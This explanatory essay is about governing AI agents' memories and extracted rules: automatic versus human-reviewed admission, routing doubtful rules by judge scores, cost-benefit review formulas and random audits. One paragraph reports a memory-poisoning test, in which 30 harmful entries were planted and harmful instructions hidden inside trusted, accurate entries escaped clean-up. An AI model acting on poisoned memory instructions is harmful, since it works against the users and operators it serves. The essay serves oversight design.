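GitHub has made the most detailed case for automatic admission. It argues that finding the right information for a task is hard, but checking a stored claim against the code is easy. So Copilot stores memories freely and relies on checking each one before use. In one test, GitHub deliberately lowered the memory's quality by including many notes from code changes that developers had abandoned. Copilot's code reviewer still did better with this memory than without it. Its precision, the share of its findings that are right, rose by 3%, and its recall, the share of real problems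 it finds, rose by 4%.

Convenience is another argument for saving rules without review. Anthropic presents Claude Code's auto memory as a way for Claude to learn from corrections without effort by the user. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, also applies new rules from users' comments immediately by default. Taheri's *Governed Memory* takes a third approach, in which software enforces a policy on what agents may store and no person approves each entry. Munirathinam contrasts this with memorywire's approval step.

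Many rules also matter too little to justify asking a person to approve them. If an agent wrongly records that a developer likes long commit messages (the notes that describe a code change), the developer can correct it in a few seconds. The error is also much easier to notice when an overlong message is on the screen than in a queue of proposed rules.

Critics of this policy can reply that a wrong rule does harm before anyone corrects it, and that nobody may notice the harm. Finding wrong rules afterwards is difficult. Munirathinam tested seven ways to clean a memory after someone had planted 30 harmful entries in it. The best method deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64, on a scale where doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. It failed on harmful instructions inside otherwise accurate entries from trusted sources.

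Extraction errors tend to appear in rules that are mostly right and come from trusted sources. For example, the refund rule that is missing its premium exception comes from the shop's own policy. Deleting rules from untrusted sources would leave it in place, and deleting every rule from the refund policy would remove the good ones too. A team that corrects errors later therefore needs another way to find them, such as a check before each use, customer complaints or regular audits.

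As a compromise, CodeRabbit lets customers set a delay of up to 30 days, during which administrators may approve or reject each new rule that came from a comment. If nobody acts, the rule takes effect at the deadline. This gives administrators time to review rules without letting the queue block useful ones forever, but if they don't review them, the delay holds up good rules without catching bad ones. A team that uses such a setting should record which rules a person approved and which took effect only because the deadline passed.

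### Sending only selected rules to a person

In *SAGE*, Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) describe a system that admits most rules automatically and sends the doubtful ones to people. Their company, Centific, turns clients' long guidelines into instructions for workers who label data. Most of the extracted rules are therefore meant for people, though SAGE also produces a specification for a quality-checking agent.

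A model proposes rules from the guidelines and records each rule's source passage, type and confidence. It then rewrites each rule into a form with 26 fields. Software checks the form's structure and looks for duplicate or contradictory rules. Next, an LLM judge scores each rule from 1 to 5 on five criteria: clarity, suitability for its audience, coverage of all conditions and edge cases, correct category and appropriate severity.

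The lowest score decides what happens:

- If every score is 4 or 5, the system admits the rule.
- If the lowest score is 2 or 3, the rule goes to a person.
- If any score is 1, the system rejects the rule.

Using the lowest score prevents a high average from hiding one serious weakness. A rule with four 5s and a 2 for completeness averages 4.4, but a person still checks it. A person also checks every rule that the model inferred rather than found stated in the guidelines, whatever its scores. This exception is sensible because an inferred rule can be clear and complete even if the model made it up.

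SAGE extracted 3,896 rules from 115 documents. It admitted 2,782 (71.4%) automatically, sent 1,114 (28.6%) to people and rejected none. A search for duplicates then removed 117 rules, including 84 that the judge had passed. SAGE also found 1,040 gaps where the guidelines were unclear. It turns such gaps into questions for people, so they have more to do than review the 28.6% of rules sent to them.

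People spent seven to nine minutes reviewing rules for one complex document. If it had the average number of rules needing human review, about ten, they spent less than a minute on each. Managers estimated that inferring and structuring the rules by hand would have taken 433 minutes.

Sedigin and colleagues report that 3.2% of SAGE's rules were hallucinations, compared with 15.7% for a version that used the same models but had no rule store, validation, consistency checks or human review. These figures measure text similarity. Software compares each rule with every source sentence and counts the rule as a hallucination if the closest match scores below 0.40, or as supported if it scores 0.65 or above. About 12% of the rules scored between these limits and were counted as neither. A refund rule that says "$500 or more" where the policy has "above $500" would almost certainly count as supported,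 because nearly all the wording matches.

The judge doesn't fill this gap, because none of its five scores measures whether the source supports the rule. A clear, well-categorised rule requiring a receipt could get full marks even if the policy never mentions one. The completeness score is meant to cover missing conditions, but LLM judges are weak at finding omissions.

A simpler way to select rules is by how independent their evidence is. If five agents make the same claim, they may have discovered it separately, or they may all have read the same outdated note. Qi and colleagues' GovMem system groups observations that share a source, prompt or tool so that they don't count as separate support. It also looks for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies. Then it admits the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

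Qi and colleagues compared GovMem with other policies on 120 candidates from their own project, 67 of which people had judged safe to admit.

| Policy | Candidates sent to a person | Safe candidates admitted directly | Share of admitted candidates that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit every candidate | 0% | 100% | 44.2% |
| Check source and scope | 4.2% | 98.5% | 37.1% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 to decide | 37.5% | 97.0% | 9.7% |
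| Review every candidate without independent evidence | 49.2% | 88.1% | 3.3% |
| GovMem | 69.2% | 44.8% | 3.2% |

The policy of reviewing every candidate that lacked independent evidence sent 59 to people and admitted two unsafe ones. GovMem sent 83 and admitted one, so it took 24 more reviews to keep out one more unsafe candidate. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem has no clear advantage over the simpler policy. GPT-5.5 sent 45 to people but admitted seven unsafe ones. These figures assume that people correctly judge the candidates they review.

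Choosing what a person must check works best when two separate records should match. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese programme that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements. GPT-4o extracts details from invoices and other documents, and software compares them with the applicant's form. Reviewers check any mismatches. In a test of 200 applications, reviewers could skip about 76% of the individual checks. About 88% of the system's outputs were accurate, and most of the errors were minor or easy to spot. In actual use, reviewers became about 20% more productive.

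An extracted rule usually has no second record, like the applicant's form, to check it against. Comparing several extractions of the same rule won't reveal an exception that all of them omit.

The main objection to reviewing only selected rules is that no one sees the mistakes the AI made confidently. A team can address this only by also checking some of the rules admitted without review. The team must decide how likely and how serious an error has to be to justify a review.

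### When a review is worth its cost

A simple comparison can help with that decision. The inequality below is a deliberate simplification and doesn't come from any of the studies discussed. A person should review a rule before admission when:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

- **p** is the chance that the rule is wrong after the automatic checks.
- **d** is the reviewer's catch rate.
- **L** is the loss that a wrong rule would cause over its life.
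- **c** is the cost of the review, including the delay.
- **f** is the chance that the reviewer rejects a good rule.
- **V** is the value of that good rule.

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. The right side is the cost of the review, including the value of any good rule that the reviewer rejects.

In SAGE, experts labelled 300 rules without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge had a precision of 0.941. If that precision holds for all 2,782 rules the judge admitted, 5.9% of them, or about 164, are wrong. A reviewer who read all 2,782 and caught a third of the errors, as the physicians did with the drafted replies, would remove about 55 wrong rules.

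Ignoring false rejections, the review is worthwhile when L is greater than c ÷ (p × d). With p at 0.059 and d at one third, that is about 51 times c. If each review takes one minute, reading all the admitted rules takes about 46 hours, or 51 minutes for each wrong rule removed. A wrong refund rule that delays one customer a day could waste more time than that within a few weeks, while a wrong rule about the wording of a greeting may never do so.

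These results depend heavily on uncertain numbers. The figures that Sedigin and colleagues report are consistent with about 14 wrong rules among roughly 237 that the judge passed. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 3.5% to 10%, or roughly 100 to 270 wrong rules among those admitted. Better working conditions for reviewers would also change the result. If placing the right source sentence next to each rule helped the reviewer catch 80% of the errors, the break-even loss would fall from 51c to 21c.

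Counting false rejections can reverse the decision about whether to review a rule. Suppose there is a 5.9% chance that the refund rule has lost its premium exception, and a review costs the shop $10. Without the exception, four premium customers a week wait for a manager, and each wait costs $20 in staff time and goodwill. If nobody notices for 26 weeks, L is $2,080. A reviewer who catches a third of such errors then saves $41 on average, which is more than the review costs.

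Suppose the reviewer also rejects 5% of good rules. If a good refund rule is worth $300 to the shop, these rejections cost $14 per review on average. That brings the total cost of a review to $24, which is still less than the review saves. If a good rule is worth $1,000, the total rises to $57 and the review costs more than it saves.

The inequality uses averages, so it can mislead a shop that couldn't survive one very large loss. Such a shop should review any rule that could cause a loss that large, even if the review saves little on average. It should also use separate catch rates for different kinds of error where it can.

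### How to lower the loss from a wrong rule

Most attempts to make review cheaper focus on p, the chance of an error. Lowering L can be just as effective. The loss has roughly these parts:

L = harm per use × uses per week × weeks in force + cost of cleaning up

An expiry date limits how long a rule stays in force. If the shop's refund rule expired after four weeks, its missing exception would cost $320 instead of $2,080. The average saving from a review would then be about $6, less than the $10 the review costs. A correct rule would expire too, so the shop would have to extract it again every four weeks.

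The shop would need a fixed end date for this, because a limit like Copilot's 28 days can restart whenever an agent checks and uses a memory.

A rule with a narrow scope is used less often. If CodeRabbit extracts a rule from developers' discussion of a proposed code change, the rule applies only to that change until developers merge the change, when the rule becomes available to the whole project. For private projects, CodeRabbit by default applies all of an organisation's rules in every review. It warns that a rule about handling errors in Python could then affect reviews of web interface components written in React.

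A rule's L can therefore grow from small to large without any change to its text. The best time for a person to review the rule is just before its scope widens. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* recommends something similar for local memory files. When a note about a project proves stable and useful to the team, someone should check it against the code, move it into a shared instruction file and have colleagues review the change in the usual way. Most notes are never moved, so people review only the few that will affect everyone.

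A mistaken clean-up does less damage when it is easy to reverse, but users need to know how reversal works. If a user asks Copilot to forget a cloud memory, the agent only marks it down. Someone has to use the settings on GitHub to delete it permanently. memorywire's recovery tool lets an operator preview every deletion and restore deleted entries afterwards.

Deleting a rule doesn't reverse what the agent did while following it. The shop can restore a premium customer's privilege, but it may not recover $4,000 that it refunded by mistake. Rules that control payments, data deletion or messages to customers have a high L even if an administrator can remove them with one click. L is also high for rules used to train a model, because nobody can simply delete what the model has learned.

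SAGE's routing does not directly account for these differences. The judge checks whether a rule's severity level is appropriate, but SAGE routes a minor rule and a severe one the same way if their scores are the same. For a refund agent, it would make sense to have a person check every rule that can release money and use the judge's scores to route only the rest.

### Disagreement between judges

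A team can also find the rules with a high p by asking a second judge. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease without seeing the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini then split the answers into single claims and compared each claim with passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4, acting as the second judge, checked 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted and disagreed with it on 11 of them.

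A doctor with more than ten years of experience then reviewed all 11 disputed claims and a random sample of 89 from the other 289, without seeing the models' verdicts. Three of the 11 were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 (2.2%). Masimov and colleagues conclude that human reviewers should concentrate on the disputed claims.

The table applies the inequality to both groups and to the rules that SAGE admitted, again ignoring false rejections.

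| Group | Share wrong | Break-even loss if the reviewer catches a third | Break-even loss if the reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims that the second judge disputed | 27.3% | 11c | 5c |
| Rules that SAGE admitted | 5.9% | 51c | 21c |
| Accepted claims that the second judge did not dispute | 2.2% | 136c | 57c |

If a review takes one minute, checking a disputed claim saves time on average when an error would waste more than 11 minutes. For an undisputed claim, the error would have to waste more than two and a quarter hours.

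The groups were small and only one doctor reviewed them. The 95% intervals are 9.7% to 56.6% for disputed claims and 0.6% to 7.8% for the others, so the break-even loss could be between 5c and 31c for the first group and between 38c and 500c for the second. Checking disputed claims is still the better use of a reviewer's time throughout these ranges.

The five errors were similar to those in extracted rules, and none was an outright invention. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another excluded a blood pressure of 130 from a target range that includes it, much as a refund rule might wrongly include a refund of exactly $500.

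Disputed claims are more likely to be wrong, but most errors may still be among the undisputed ones. If 2.2% of the 289 undisputed claims were wrong, that group contained six or seven errors, about twice as many as the disputed group. A team that reviewed only the 11 disputed claims would therefore have seen about a third of all the errors while reading less than 4% of the claims, which is still a very good use of its time.

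The second judge may have missed some errors because the same model wrote the answers. Repeating the same check can find more errors. A single run of the first judge found 36 to 41% of the confirmed errors, while three runs together found 71 to 80%. The confirmed errors include only those the system flagged at least once, so these percentages overstate the share of all errors it would find.

When a second judge objects to a rule, a person should check the rule instead of a model rewriting it automatically. In the cardiology system, fewer than 51% of the claims that the first judge flagged were real hallucinations, but a model rewrote all of them. These rewrites introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the system had flagged but left in its final answers. In the shop, if a judge wrongly objected to the premium exception, a model could remove the exception from a correct rule.

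### Random audits of admitted rules

A team has to check a random sample of the rules that nobody questioned to find out how many errors remain among them, because neither scores nor disagreements show this. The doctor's review of the 89 undisputed claims is a good model, because the claims were chosen at random and the doctor didn't know what the judges had concluded.

A team can check a larger share of the risky rules as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall error rate:

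overall error rate = (share of rules in group A × error rate in A) + (share in group B × error rate in B)

In the cardiology study, the disputed claims made up 11 of the 300, so the estimated error rate is (11/300 × 27.3%) + (289/300 × 2.2%), or about 3.2%. Dividing the five errors by the 100 claims reviewed would give 5%, which is too high because the doctor reviewed every disputed claim but fewer than a third of the others.

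If the shop checks 100 admitted rules and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after such an audit is 3 divided by the number of rules checked, so the shop would have to check about 300 rules without finding an error to show that the rate is probably below 1%.

The auditor can also miss errors. If an auditor catches a third of the wrong rules and finds that 2% of the rules are wrong, the true figure is probably about 6%. Since an audit covers far fewer rules than a full review, the auditor has time to write down each source's conditions before reading the extracted rule. The shop can plant errors in the audit too, to measure how many the auditor catches.

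Auditors also need to agree on what counts as wrong. In the study by Qi and colleagues, the two people who first judged the 133 candidates agreed on only 78. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or ask for more evidence, and they never both wanted to admit the same candidate. A team that needs only a yes-or-no verdict will probably have less trouble, but it should still decide in advance whether, for example, a true but useless rule counts as an error.

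When an audit finds a wrong rule, the shop can use its provenance records to look for others from the same document, model or batch. If the extraction model dropped one exception that began with "unless", it may have dropped more. The shop can then send all rules from passages with that word to a person until another audit shows that the problem is gone. It should also audit rejected rules occasionally, because otherwise it can't estimate f, the chance that a reviewer rejects a good rule.

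### Why unedited approvals are weak evidence

When a reviewer approves a rule without changing it, SAGE records the approval as calibration data, an example for adjusting the judge so that its scores better match people's decisions. Sedigin and colleagues expect this to reduce the amount of review over successive uses.

An unedited approval can mean that the rule was right or that the reviewer missed an error. Suppose 30 of 100 rules in the queue are wrong and the reviewer catches ten. If the reviewer approves the other 90 without edits, 20 of the approved rules are wrong. A judge adjusted to match those approvals would learn to accept the kinds of error that people overlook. It would then send fewer such rules to people, and reviewers would make fewer corrections, which could look like an improvement.

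Reviewers also tend to keep a model's output. Marques and colleagues studied a second Portuguese programme, in which reviewers summarise companies' funding applications. The researchers measured how similar the reviewers' summaries were to GPT-4o's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.77 for 50 past applications that people had summarised without AI, and 0.99 for 11 later applications where reviewers had the AI summary to work from.

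Marques and colleagues see this as a sign that the tool helps reviewers produce more consistent summaries, and it may well do so. But the 0.99 can't show that GPT-4o's summaries had improved, because the reviewers were no longer writing their own. Anyone who used the later summaries to grade GPT-4o would be comparing the model largely with its own text.

Approvals from a review queue are also weak calibration data because the queue contains only rules that the judge doubted or the model inferred. Reviewing it cannot uncover confident mistakes among the 2,782 rules that SAGE admitted. The 300 rules that experts labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts are much better for calibration, and random audits can supply more labels of that kind.
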